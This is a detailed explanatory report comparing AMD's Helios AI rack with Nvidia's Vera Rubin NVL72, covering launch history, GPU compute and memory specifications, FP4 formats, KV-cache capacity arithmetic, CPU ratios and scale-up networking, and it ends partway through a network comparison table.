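# AMD's Helios rack as a competitor to Nvidia's Vera Rubin

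## What Helios and Vera Rubin are, and how AMD presented Helios in July 2026

Helios is a computer for training and running large AI models. AMD, an American chip designer, launched it in San Francisco on July 23, 2026. It is a rack-scale system, meaning a cabinet of processors, switches, power and cooling that a customer buys and runs as one computer. The cabinet holds 72 Instinct MI455X GPUs (graphics processing units), which do most of the arithmetic in AI work, and 18 EPYC "Venice" CPUs, which prepare data and assign tasks.

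Helios competes with the Vera Rubin NVL72 from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. That rack also has 72 GPUs, called Rubin, along with 36 Vera CPUs, and Nvidia sells it for the same two jobs. Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin will train a model with a quarter of the GPUs that its previous-generation Blackwell racks need, and serve it at a tenth of the cost.

### Why large models run on racks

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer multiplies with an input. The model's input and output text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the computer runs the model on trillions of tokens and corrects the weights along the way. During inference, it uses the trained model to generate text one token at a time, usually while a user waits.

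Training and inference need memory for different things. Training has to store the intermediate results of every layer, the corrections to every weight and the records of the procedure that applies those corrections. Inference needs none of this, as the textbook chapter *Scaling Across Hardware* explains, but the model must relate each new token to all the text so far. To avoid recomputing that text each time, the GPU stores a compact record of each earlier token. These records make up the KV cache, named after the "key" and "value" vectors in each record. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the cache's size at 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that compresses the cache, and at 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia's projections for Vera Rubin include premium services with 400,000 tokens in the cache. At that length, one user's cache takes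 up 28 GB with DeepSeek-V3 and 206 GB with Llama 3.1 405B.

The weights and cache are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks right beside the GPU. Helios and Vera Rubin use its fourth generation, HBM4. The space the weights take up depends on the number format. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits and FP4 in 4, and using fewer bits increases speed but reduces precision. For its first 72-GPU rack, Nvidia presented FP8 as the format for training and FP4 as the format for inference.

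A single eight-GPU server can run out of memory when it serves a large model to many users. A model with 2 trillion weights takes 1 TB in FP4. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM and an MI455X has 432 GB, so the model doesn't fit on one GPU but does fit on eight of either kind. A hundred users with 400,000 tokens each would add 2.8 TB of cache, even at DeepSeek's compressed rate. The total of 3.8 TB is more than eight Rubin GPUs (2.3 TB) or eight MI455Xs (3.5 TB) can hold.

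So engineers split the model. Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *How to Scale Your Model*, a textbook from Google DeepMind, name four main ways:

- Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a full copy of the model and different text to work on.
- Tensor parallelism cuts single multiplications into pieces.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different GPUs.
- Expert parallelism spreads out the parts of a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights for any one token.

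All of these require GPUs to exchange data. Adding GPUs reduces the time spent on arithmetic but increases the amount of data to exchange. Once the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic, the system is "communication bound" and more GPUs add little speed.

Expert parallelism matters most here because mixtures of experts have become standard in the most capable models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them per token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small router picks eight experts for each token, and a ninth works on every token. If the experts sit on different GPUs, each of these layers has to send every token to the GPUs that hold its experts and then collect the results.

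Two kinds of network carry that traffic. The scale-up network lets each GPU read the others' memory, and the slower scale-out network joins servers or racks into a cluster. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the speeds for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, the rack before Vera Rubin. A GPU reads its own HBM at 8 TB/s and another GPU's memory at 900 GB/s over NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up link. Over InfiniBand or Ethernet, the usual scale-out links, it gets 100 GB/s, so a token that leaves the rack travels at a ninth of the NVLink speed.

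Zhao and colleagues worked out what a gap of this kind does to a user. Suppose each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ≈ 6 MB per layer

Over a 50 GB/s InfiniBand link, this takes 121 microseconds. That time doubles because two batches take turns, and the model has 61 layers, so each token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds and a user gets at most 67 tokens a second. With NVLink at 900 GB/s, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues call that figure purely theoretical, and it is generous because they assume that computing never takes longer than communicating, which is usually false for long texts.

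Measured gains are smaller and depend on the load. In *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026), researchers spread the experts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash over 64 GPUs instead of eight in one NVL72 rack. Each GPU held six experts instead of 48, which freed memory. At 128 tokens per GPU, a layer took 103 microseconds instead of 182. The wider spread saved no work at one token per GPU or at very large batches.

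Rack boundaries matter just as much in training. Nvidia's engineers report in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that their software could spread one group of experts across several racks without warning, which moved the group's traffic from NVLink to InfiniBand. They had to give the scheduler a map of which GPUs shared a rack. Older software also doesn't automatically benefit from a rack. Sul and colleagues tested existing mixture-of-experts training systems on an NVL72, and a naive baseline built from standard parts beat all of them in nearly half of the configurations. Their rewrite raised training throughput by 41% in a production run on 512 GPUs.

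### Nvidia's 72-GPU format and AMD's eight-GPU servers

Nvidia set the format on March 18, 2024, with the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs that it said "acts as a single GPU" (Nvidia, 2024). It continued to sell eight-GPU boards alongside the rack. In its main comparison, Nvidia projected that the rack would run inference on a 1.8-trillion-parameter model 30 times faster per GPU than nine eight-GPU H100 servers connected by InfiniBand. The rack's chips were also a generation newer and used FP4, so the links between its GPUs can account for only part of the projected speedup.

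AMD's 2025 product, the MI355X, was sold in servers of eight GPUs. AMD also offered a cabinet with 128 of them and called it rack-scale. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *AMD Advancing AI*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, objected that the cabinet was just sixteen separate servers. A GPU in one server reached a GPU in the next over Ethernet at 400 gigabits a second, or 50 GB/s, against 900 GB/s inside Nvidia's rack. They estimated that exchanges between GPUs would run at least 18 times slower on AMD's machines, which matches the ratio of those two speeds. They thought the MI355X could compete with Nvidia's eight-GPU servers for small and medium models, since it cost a third less to own, but that it could not compete for frontier inference or training. They expected AMD's first true rack-scale system to come with the next generation, the MI400 series, which Helios uses.

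### Helios in public, June 2025 to July 2026

AMD first previewed Helios on June 12, 2025, at the event where it launched the MI355X (AMD, 2025). The preview consisted of a name, a parts list and a projection of up to ten times the MI355X's inference performance on mixture-of-experts models.

On October 14, 2025, AMD publicly showed a static display of the Helios rack at the summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes open hardware designs. The rack follows Open Rack Wide, a double-width specification from Meta. At the time, AMD described Helios as a reference design that server makers could adopt and alter, and expected "volume deployment" in 2026. AMD's blog post that day listed 31 TB of HBM4 memory and a theoretical peak of 2.9 exaflops (2.9 billion billion operations a second) in FP4. Both figures were the same at the launch nine months later.

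At the CES trade show in Las Vegas on January 5, 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, brought a full rack on stage and called it the "world's best AI rack", as The American Bazaar (2026) reported. Nvidia presented Vera Rubin NVL72 at the same show on the same day. In its CES release, AMD pitched Helios for training trillion-parameter models and introduced the MI440X, a smaller eight-GPU product for companies that have their own server rooms and do not need a full rack. In March, Nvidia announced that the Vera Rubin platform's chips were in full production and would ship in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026).

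The rest came within four days in July 2026:

- **July 20.** AMD announced that Microsoft would deploy Helios in its Azure cloud, for inference, with shipments to customers from the second half of 2026.
- **July 22.** AMD and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a deployment of up to 2 gigawatts, a measure of the electricity that the machines draw. The first gigawatt is to start in the first half of 2027, and Anthropic named both training and serving Claude as its purpose.
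- **July 23.** AMD launched the rack. Su said it was "in full production" and would ship from the end of the third quarter, and OpenAI's computing chief, Sachin Katti, expected to deploy it from late in the year, as Reuters reported in a story that The Straits Times ran as *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026).

### AMD's case at the launch

In its product announcement, AMD (2026) presented Helios as a single rack design for large-scale inference, frontier training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), which customers could deploy as anything from one cabinet to a gigawatt cluster. AMD claimed 50% more HBM, 6% more HBM bandwidth, 15% more peak FP4 compute and 50% more scale-out bandwidth than Vera Rubin NVL72. Buyers can check the memory claim most easily. In the example above, with a 2-trillion-weight model and very long conversations, the larger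 memory has room for about 50% more users. AMD gave no such comparison for the scale-up network, which lets the rack work as one machine.

AMD's second theme was openness. Nvidia owns NVLink, while Helios uses UALoE (UALink over Ethernet) for scale-up, standards-based Ethernet for scale-out, and Meta's published cabinet design. Several manufacturers, including HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, will build the systems. The appeal for buyers is a choice of suppliers and less dependence on one company's switches and cables. AMD's claim to openness is weaker for some layers than for others. Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that UALoE was AMD's own Infinity Fabric protocol with a new label rather than real UALink.

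AMD also claimed that Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin, a figure that combines AMD's own throughput estimates with projected rental prices. The footnotes to the other comparisons cite published specifications or AMD's modelling. Fierce Network, a trade publication, cautioned in *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) that these were AMD's benchmarks and that nobody independent had run them.

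Pareekh Jain, an outside analyst quoted the same week in Singal's (2026) *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet*, had a more mixed view. He thought Nvidia was ahead on raw inference speed and the links between chips, while AMD was ahead on memory, openness and value for the price and power. He judged Helios well suited to both training large models and high-volume inference.

Reuters described inference as the part of the market where AMD most wanted to take share from Nvidia. In its two launch documents, AMD promises both training and inference, but every result tied to a particular model is for inference, measured in tokens per GPU or tokens per dollar. Neither document includes a training result for Helios. Microsoft also ordered the rack for inference. Anthropic's stated plan to train on Helios, starting in 2027, is so far a better sign than AMD's documents that the rack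 can do both.

Reuters called Helios AMD's second generation of AI servers, while AMD's main launch release, *AAI 2026* (2026), called it "its first rack-scale AI solution". Reuters did not explain its count, but AMD's earlier language probably accounts for the difference. In June 2025 AMD had used "rack-scale" for its MI350-series cabinets, which were already on their way to Oracle and others, and by that usage Helios is the second. By October AMD was calling Helios its first rack-scale design "engineered specifically for frontier AI workloads". Helios is the first by the technical definition of rack-scale, which requires a single scale-up network across all the GPUs in the cabinet. This matters to buyers because Nvidia has been shipping and repairing 72-GPU racks since the Blackwell generation, and AMD has no such record.

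### What a buyer has to settle

Someone filling a data center in 2026 or 2027 needs answers to seven questions, and a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. Do the processors, the memory and the cabinet match Nvidia's once both companies' figures are on the same basis?
2. Can the network keep 72 GPUs busy inside the rack, and many racks busy together?
3. Does the 30% advantage in tokens per dollar hold for other models, other response speeds and the prices that customers really pay?
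4. Will the buyer's training and inference programs run well on ROCm, AMD's software for programming its GPUs, if engineers wrote them for Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA?
5. What have OpenAI, Anthropic and the other customers committed themselves to, and what does a rack cost them after the shares and investments that came with the deals?
6. How many racks had AMD shipped by December 2026, and what did "full production" mean in July?
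7. Can a building with power, cooling and floor space for one of the two racks take the other?

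## Comparing the processors, memory and rack hardware

A Helios rack has 50% more GPU memory than Vera Rubin NVL72 and about 20% more memory bandwidth (the rate at which the GPUs read that memory). Its peak arithmetic speed is also 15% higher if both companies count every operation. Vera Rubin has twice as many CPUs and a faster link between each CPU and its GPUs. The table compares the specifications AMD published at the launch with those on Nvidia's current product page. One petaflops is a thousandth of an exaflops.

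| | MI455X | Rubin GPU | Helios rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Helios against Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | – | – | 72 | 72 | equal |
| CPUs | – | – | 18 | 36 | −50% |
| FP4 peak, all operations counted | 40.26 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 2.90 exaflops | 2.52 exaflops | +15% |
| FP4 peak, using Nvidia's inference figure | 40.26 petaflops | 50 petaflops | 2.90 exaflops | 3.60 exaflops | −19% |
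| FP8 peak | 20.13 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | 1.45 exaflops | 1.26 exaflops | +15% |
| HBM4 capacity | 432 GB | 288 GB | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | +50% |
| HBM4 bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 1,670 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | +21% per GPU |

AMD's web page rounds the FP4 peak to 40 petaflops. The unrounded figure comes from two articles about the launch, StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* and Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*.

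Manufacturers that build racks from AMD's reference design can change the CPUs, their memory and the network cards, so a buyer should check those parts in the manufacturer's quotation. They can't change the HBM, because it comes inside the GPU package.

### How AMD builds the MI455X

Chipmakers can't print a piece of silicon above a certain size, so both companies assemble each GPU from several pieces. *Vera Rubin*, another SemiAnalysis report (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), describes Rubin as two compute dies of that maximum size, made on a 3-nanometer process, with eight stacks of HBM beside them.

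AMD divides the arithmetic among eight smaller chiplets, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes on its newer 2-nanometer process. Four chiplets sit on top of each of two base dies, which hold the cache and the connections to memory. TSMC makes the base dies and two input/output dies on a 3-nanometer process because their circuits gain little from the newer one.

Each base die connects to six HBM4 stacks, so the MI455X has twelve stacks and Rubin has eight. Each stack holds 36 GB on both GPUs, so AMD's capacity lead comes entirely from the four extra stacks.

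The lead in arithmetic has a different cause. The MI455X has 256 compute units, the same number as its predecessor, the MI355X, and slightly fewer transistors than Rubin (320 billion against 336 billion). Its FP4 peak is still four times the MI355X's, and StorageReview attributes all of that gain to each unit doing more work per clock cycle.

AMD also rebuilt the cache, the small, fast memory for data that the GPU is about to reuse. The MI455X has 192 MB of cache with 54 TB/s of bandwidth, and one read can now supply several compute units that need the same weights. StorageReview says this provides up to four times the effective read bandwidth. AMD is catching up to Nvidia here, as Nvidia's GPUs have had a similar function since the Hopper generation, according to Tom's Hardware.

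### Peak arithmetic: 15% ahead or 19% behind

In a July brochure, AMD (2026) claims up to 15% more peak speed than Rubin in the 4-, 6- and 8-bit formats and 26% more in 16-bit formats. The divisions are correct:

FP4: 40.26 ÷ 35 = 1.15

FP8: 20.13 ÷ 17.5 = 1.15

FP16: 5.03 ÷ 4 = 1.26

The gap is wider at 16 bits because Nvidia doubled the width of its matrix units only for FP4 and FP8, as Chu and colleagues explain. Nvidia expects most training and inference to move to those formats.

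However, Nvidia's page lists two FP4 figures per GPU, 35 petaflops for training and 50 for inference. The inference figure comes to 3.6 exaflops per rack, which puts Helios 19% behind. According to Nvidia's footnotes, the training figure is "dense" and the inference figure is "sparse". A dense figure counts every multiplication the hardware carries out, while a sparse figure also counts multiplications it skips because one of the numbers is zero. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reproduced an earlier version of Nvidia's table that had no "sparse" label on the inference row.

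Nvidia's earlier GPUs could skip zeros only in a fixed pattern, with two zeros in every group of four numbers. This doubled the advertised peak performance, but programmers mostly ignored it because forcing half the numbers to zero made models less accurate. Rubin detects zeros already in the data as it passes through, without altering other values or requiring changes to the program. The speedup therefore depends on how many zeros a model produces.

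As a rough estimate, if the time for a job falls in proportion to the share of multiplications skipped, Rubin matches the MI455X when it can skip about 13% of them (35 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 40.2) and reaches 50 petaflops at 30% (35 ÷ 0.70 = 50). Real hardware will need somewhat higher percentages, since finding zeros is never perfectly efficient.

Chu and colleagues expected this method to be used much more than the old one. But they reported that many engineers doubted it would work well, and they thought it "very possible" that the 50-petaflop figure was purely marketing. For planning, it is safer to compare Nvidia's 35 petaflops with AMD's 40.26, and Nvidia uses the lower figure for training. A buyer counting on more than 35 for inference should measure performance on the model they plan to run.

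Neither peak figure shows how fast the hardware will run in practice. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD conceded in a launch session that real performance is likely to be much lower than the peak. A 15% lead is small enough that differences in software could cancel it.

The MI455X's 2.4-fold lead over Rubin at 32 bits, reported by StorageReview, applies only to vector arithmetic (315 teraflops, or trillions of operations a second, against 130). For 32-bit matrix multiplication, Tom's Hardware lists Rubin as faster, at 400 teraflops against the MI455X's 315.

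### MXFP4 and NVFP4

Even the dense figures use different number formats. AMD quotes its peak for MXFP4, an open standard, and Nvidia quotes its peak for NVFP4, a format it designed. Both use the same 4-bit encoding, which can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Real weights take many other values, so both formats group the numbers into blocks and store one scale per block. The GPU multiplies each 4-bit value by its block's scale to recover an approximation of the original.

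In standard MXFP4, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, which must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 numbers with a scale that need not be a power of two, plus a further scale for the whole table of numbers. If the largest value in a block is 7, MXFP4 has to store it as 6 with a scale of 1, or as 6 or 8 with a scale of 2. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.125 and store it as 6.75, which reduces the error from 1 to 0.25. Smaller blocks also help because an unusually large number reduces the precision of fewer neighbors. NVFP4 takes slightly more space, at about 4.5 bits per number including scales, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

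A petaflops of MXFP4 and a petaflops of NVFP4 are the same amount of arithmetic at different precision. Engineers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model in FP8 to protect its accuracy, and the MI455X runs FP8 at half its FP4 speed. If 15% of a model's arithmetic had to move to FP8 on the MI455X and none of it on Rubin, AMD's 15% lead would be gone.

AMD has narrowed the difference in hardware. The MI455X accepts blocks of 16 as well as 32, and it supports fractional scales for MXFP4, which AMD says make FP4 training practical. The new scale format, which AMD describes as E5M3, has five exponent bits and three fraction bits. It gains the fifth exponent bit by dropping the sign, which a scale doesn't need. These options probably let the MI455X come close to NVFP4's accuracy, but a model tuned for NVFP4 still needs to be converted and retested for accuracy before anyone relies on it.

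### Memory bandwidth, before and after October 2026

AMD's lead in memory capacity has been stable, but its lead in bandwidth has changed several times, so comparisons that mix documents of different dates will be wrong.

Nvidia first advertised 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin in 2025. According to Chu and colleagues, it then raised the target to 22 TB/s to catch up with AMD and asked memory makers for HBM4 that ran well above the industry-standard speed. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues reported that the suppliers were struggling and predicted that the first Rubin GPUs would ship with closer to 20 TB/s.

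AMD's memory bandwidth figure for the MI455X rose over the same period. A pre-launch AMD brochure gives 19.6 TB/s, marked as an engineering projection. At launch the figure was 23.3 TB/s, which AMD compared with Nvidia's 22 TB/s to claim a 6% lead.

In late October 2026, Nvidia cut Rubin's official bandwidth to 19.2 TB/s, a change that *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) describes as a quiet edit. The rack's total bandwidth fell from 1,580 to 1,400 TB/s, while its memory capacity and computing speed stayed the same (PCWPlus, *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*). Nvidia said the old numbers were preliminary targets and the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production, according to *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (TecStudio, 2026). The same edit lowered the speed of the links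 between GPUs.

AMD now leads by 21% in HBM bandwidth per GPU. By mid-November, it was claiming up to 20% more HBM bandwidth than Vera Rubin. Helios is 11% behind if AMD's old brochure is compared with Nvidia's old table.

AMD's target was easier to reach because it uses more stacks. Each HBM4 stack has a connection 2,048 bits wide, so AMD's twelve stacks reach 23.3 TB/s if each wire carries about 7.6 gigabits a second. With eight stacks, Nvidia needed about 10.7 gigabits a second per wire for its original target and needs 9.4 for the revised one. AMD's figure still dates from before customers had its racks, whereas Nvidia has already corrected its own for production hardware. A similar correction from AMD is less likely because its target requires a lower speed per wire.

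The rack's figures don't apply to Nvidia's smaller eight-GPU server, the HGX Rubin NVL8. The server's total bandwidth fell by 26%, from 176 to 130 TB/s, and its memory fell from 2.3 to 2 TB. TecStudio also reports a small cut in FP4 training speed, from 280 to 270 petaflops. These figures must also be for the eight-GPU server, since 280 petaflops is eight GPUs at 35 each.

### What the extra memory holds

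Take a model with 1 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and then one with 10 trillion, each stored once per rack at 4 bits per parameter. They occupy 0.5 TB and 5 TB. The rest of the HBM is available for KV cache, apart from some working space:

| Model | Left on Helios | Left on Vera Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 30.6 TB | 20.2 TB | 1.5 |
| 10 trillion parameters | 26.1 TB | 15.7 TB | 1.7 |

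With the smaller model loaded, Helios could hold about 1,090 of the 400,000-token DeepSeek-V3 conversations described earlier, at 28 GB each, and Vera Rubin about 720. With the larger model loaded, the numbers are 930 and 560. A model of that size would probably need more cache per token, which would lower both counts but not change the ratio between them.

The ratio of free memory on Helios to free memory on Vera Rubin grows with model size because the weights take up the same number of terabytes on each rack. Running extra copies of a model also raises the ratio. An operator who runs nine copies of the 1-trillion model, one for every eight GPUs, uses 4.5 TB for weights and has 1.6 times as much memory left on Helios as on Vera Rubin.

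Helios has room for 50% more conversations than Vera Rubin, but its maximum total output is only 21% higher, in line with its bandwidth lead. To generate a token, a GPU normally has to read the model's active weights and each user's entire cache. An MI455X with full memory needs 432 GB ÷ 23.3 TB/s = 18.5 milliseconds for one pass, and a full Rubin GPU needs 288 GB ÷ 19.2 TB/s = 15 milliseconds. Each user therefore gets at most 54 tokens a second on Helios, about a fifth fewer than the 67 on Vera Rubin. The operator could instead fill only 288 GB of each MI455X and serve the same number of users as Vera Rubin at up to 81 tokens a second each. These figures are upper limits because they leave out the time for arithmetic and for traffic between GPUs.

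Memory capacity helps least in services that generate tokens quickly. If every user receives 200 tokens a second, the GPU has 5 milliseconds per token. In that time Rubin can read 96 GB, a third of its memory, and the MI455X can read 117 GB, just over a quarter. The rest of the memory can hold only data that the GPU isn't using at that moment. Capacity also does little to speed up the processing of new prompts, which is usually limited by how fast the GPU can do arithmetic.

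Helios has 1.5 to 1.7 times as much free memory as Vera Rubin, and it can benefit fully from that space when it has to keep a lot of data that it doesn't read for every token. For example, if a user pauses for a minute and the rack has no room to keep their cache, the GPU must compute it again or fetch it from slower memory. The extra space is also most useful when a rack serves several models, or when a model reads only part of its cache for each token.

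A common training recipe needs 16 bytes for each parameter, including its gradient and optimizer state, so a 1-trillion-parameter model takes up 16 TB. That leaves 15.1 TB for intermediate results on Helios and 4.7 TB on Vera Rubin. The difference could determine whether a company can fine-tune such a model on one rack. It matters less in frontier training, where engineers spread the gradients and optimizer states over hundreds of racks.

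### CPUs and agent workloads

Agents are models that work through a task in many steps and call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The model runs on GPUs and the tools mostly run on CPUs, so agents need more CPU time per GPU than chatbots do.

Both racks have 18 compute trays with four GPUs each. A Helios tray has one Venice CPU, while a Vera Rubin tray has two Vera CPUs. In AMD's reference design, each Venice has 96 cores, for a total of 1,728 per rack. Each Vera has 88 cores, for a total of 3,168 per rack. StorageReview reports that AMD calls its ratio of one CPU to four GPUs deliberate and estimates that one of its cores is about 20% faster than one of Nvidia's. If that estimate is right, the Helios rack has about two thirds of Vera Rubin's CPU capacity. A customer can also fit the 256-core Venice and get 4,608 cores per rack, but AMD's 20% estimate is for the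 5 GHz, 96-core part.

The shortage of cores is fairly easy to fix. Operators can run tools on ordinary CPU servers elsewhere in the building, and Nvidia sells a separate rack of Vera CPUs for this. The network delay is negligible for a tool that runs for several seconds.

The link between CPU and GPU is harder to change. It matters when an agent waits for a tool and the rack moves the agent's cache from HBM to the CPU's memory. Each MI455X has a 256 GB/s connection to its CPU. Two Rubin GPUs share 1.8 TB/s, so each gets 900 GB/s when both are busy, 3.5 times as much as an MI455X. AMD's figure adds up both directions. If Nvidia's does too, moving the 28 GB cache from the example above takes 0.22 seconds on Helios and 0.06 seconds on Vera Rubin. Helios can keep more caches in HBM, so it will have to move them less often, which partly offsets its slower link.

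Helios has more HBM, but Vera Rubin can have more total memory when CPU memory is included. The Helios reference design has 1 TB per CPU, or 18 TB per rack, and AMD lists a maximum of 36 TB per rack. Nvidia lists up to 54 TB for Vera Rubin. With HBM included, the reference Helios has 49 TB and a fully equipped Vera Rubin has 75 TB.

Most buyers may get less than the full 54 TB of CPU memory. In July, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* reported an unconfirmed analysis that Nvidia would fit smaller 96 GB modules beside its CPUs. With eight modules per CPU, each rack would have 27.6 TB of CPU memory and 48 TB in total including HBM, almost the same as Helios. For agents with long idle periods, the CPU memory in a supplier's quote is worth checking as carefully as the HBM.

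### The MI450X and the price of memory

On November 12, 2026, AMD introduced a second GPU for Helios, the MI450X, with 288 GB of HBM4 in eight stacks. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the MI450X keeps the MI455X's core compute, network links and 23.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth. AMD gave no price or availability date.

A Helios rack of 72 MI450Xs has 20.7 TB of HBM, the same as Vera Rubin NVL72. In this configuration, AMD loses its 50% lead in capacity and its advantage in the KV-cache example, but keeps its 15% lead in dense FP4.

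The 23.3 TB/s bandwidth figure is surprising because, with eight stacks of standard width, each wire has to carry about 11.4 gigabits a second. That is 50% more than in the MI455X, and more than Nvidia needed for the 22 TB/s target it gave up in October. AMD may have secured faster memory for a later shipping date, but until it ships the part, the figure is less certain than the MI455X's.

AMD presents the new GPU as a way for customers to match memory to their workload. Peddie expects it to cost less than the MI455X and to suit models that fit in 288 GB. The offer is sensible if the arithmetic above is right, because a fast service with short conversations can't make much use of 432 GB. It also implies that many customers would rather save money than have the extra memory AMD emphasized in July.

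The other likely reason is that memory is scarce. A rack of MI455Xs needs 864 HBM4 stacks and a rack of MI450Xs needs 576, so AMD could build three of the smaller racks with the number of stacks needed for two of the larger, if its suppliers can make enough of the faster kind. Nvidia seems to be under the same pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* attributed the tests, which included versions with as little as 192 GB, to the memory shortage. Digital Citizen's report suggested that memory could approach a third of a Vera Rubin rack's hardware cost, and that Nvidia would rather cut CPU memory than HBM. Chu and colleagues thought that Micron, one of the three big memory makers, was effectively no longer a contender to supply Rubin's HBM4, which left Samsung and SK Hynix.

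The twelve HBM stacks on each GPU are AMD's clearest hardware advantage, but they also leave it heavily exposed to shortages of the industry's most constrained part. A contract for Helios racks should name the GPU model, since a rack with 72 GPUs can now have either 31.1 TB or 20.7 TB of HBM.

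## Judging the network inside and between racks

On current specifications, a Helios rack can move 20% more data between its GPUs than a Vera Rubin NVL72. Vera Rubin may still finish some exchanges sooner because its switches do part of the arithmetic. AMD claims 50% more bandwidth between racks, but that requires a third network card for every GPU, which most buyers will probably leave out.

### What travels between the GPUs

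When a mixture-of-experts model answers a query, every mixture-of-experts layer repeats four steps for each token:

1. The GPU that holds the user's cache relates the token to the earlier text. If tensor parallelism splits this work over several GPUs, each one computes a partial result and the group adds the results together.
2. The router picks the experts, and the GPU sends a copy of the token to each GPU that holds one of them.
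3. The experts do their calculations.
4. The results travel back to the first GPU, which adds them up and starts the next layer.

All the GPUs do this at the same time for their own users, in a joint exchange called a collective operation. Steps 2 and 4 are "all-to-all" operations, in which every GPU sends different data to many others. The addition in step 1 is an "all-reduce", in which every GPU contributes a set of numbers and receives the sum.

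Training uses the same exchanges in the forward pass through the model and again in the backward pass, which calculates a correction for each weight. GPUs that hold copies of the same weights must then average their corrections through another all-reduce, often between racks.

In a collective operation, no GPU in the group can continue until the last piece of data arrives. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) says that in AMD's own network, a fault in one connection slows the whole group to the speed of the slowest link.

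The time an exchange takes depends on both bandwidth and latency, the delay before the first data arrives. In the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example, each GPU handled 32 tokens and sent about 6 MB per layer. An MI455X can send 1.8 TB/s to other GPUs, so the transfer takes 3.4 microseconds. The round trip to the experts adds latency, which is about 2 microseconds in an example scale-up network from APNIC (2025), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. At that latency, more than a third of the communication time is delay that extra bandwidth can't shorten. With one token per GPU, the transfer takes 0.1 microseconds, so nearly all the time is delay.

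### The Helios scale-up network

AMD's earlier servers wired eight GPUs directly to one another. Helios is its first product to connect GPUs through switches. The layout appears in a detailed analysis by Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, another SemiAnalysis report. Six switch trays sit in the middle of the rack, with nine compute trays above and nine below. Each switch tray holds two Tomahawk 6 chips from Broadcom, an American chip company. Every GPU has 72 lanes of 200 gigabits a second, six to each of the twelve switch chips, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. AMD's headline figures follow from the lanes:

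72 lanes × 200 Gb/s = 14.4 Tb/s = 1.8 TB/s in each direction

1.8 TB/s × 2 directions = 3.6 TB/s per GPU

3.6 TB/s × 72 GPUs = 259 TB/s per rack, which AMD rounds to 260

The UALoE protocol lets a program on one GPU read or write another GPU's memory by address, without first arranging a message. AMD calls this a single load/store domain, and in this sense the rack has one memory. But an MI455X reads its own HBM at 23.3 TB/s and other GPUs' HBM at 1.8 TB/s, 13 times slower. The ratio is the same on Vera Rubin, so programmers have to place data carefully on both racks.

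The twelve switches also limit the damage from a fault. AMD puts the loss of bandwidth at about 3% for a broken link, 8% for a broken switch and 17% for a whole switch tray. These figures match the layout, since a GPU loses one of its 36 two-lane links, one of twelve switches or one of six trays. The GPU's copy engines switch to another path automatically, while traffic from its compute units takes about a second to rebalance. AMD says a technician can remove a switch tray while the rest of the rack keeps running. Operators can divide the rack into isolated groups of GPUs, so a GPU fault stops only the jobs in its group.

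The copper wiring is a weaker point. According to Shan and colleagues, the MI455X has trouble sending a clean 200-gigabit signal through the cables to the switch. Up to 85% of the links therefore need retimers, chips that receive a signal and send out a fresh copy. Each rack has more than 550 of them, which add cost, use power and require tedious tuning during assembly. AMD says the retimers give the links extra margin for aging, temperature and variation in manufacturing. Both accounts can be right, but Nvidia's cable backplane uses no retimers.

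### NVLink 6 and arithmetic in the switches

Nvidia announced NVLink 6 in January 2026 with the same speeds as AMD's network, 3.6 TB/s per GPU and 260 TB/s per rack, in a release that Signal Integrity Journal reproduced. In the October edit that cut Rubin's memory bandwidth, Nvidia also cut these figures by a sixth, to 3 TB/s per GPU and 216 TB/s per rack. Articles from the summer that call the two networks equal are therefore out of date.

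| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | UALoE | NVLink 6 |
| Switch trays | 6 | 9 |
| Maker of the switch chips | Broadcom | Nvidia |
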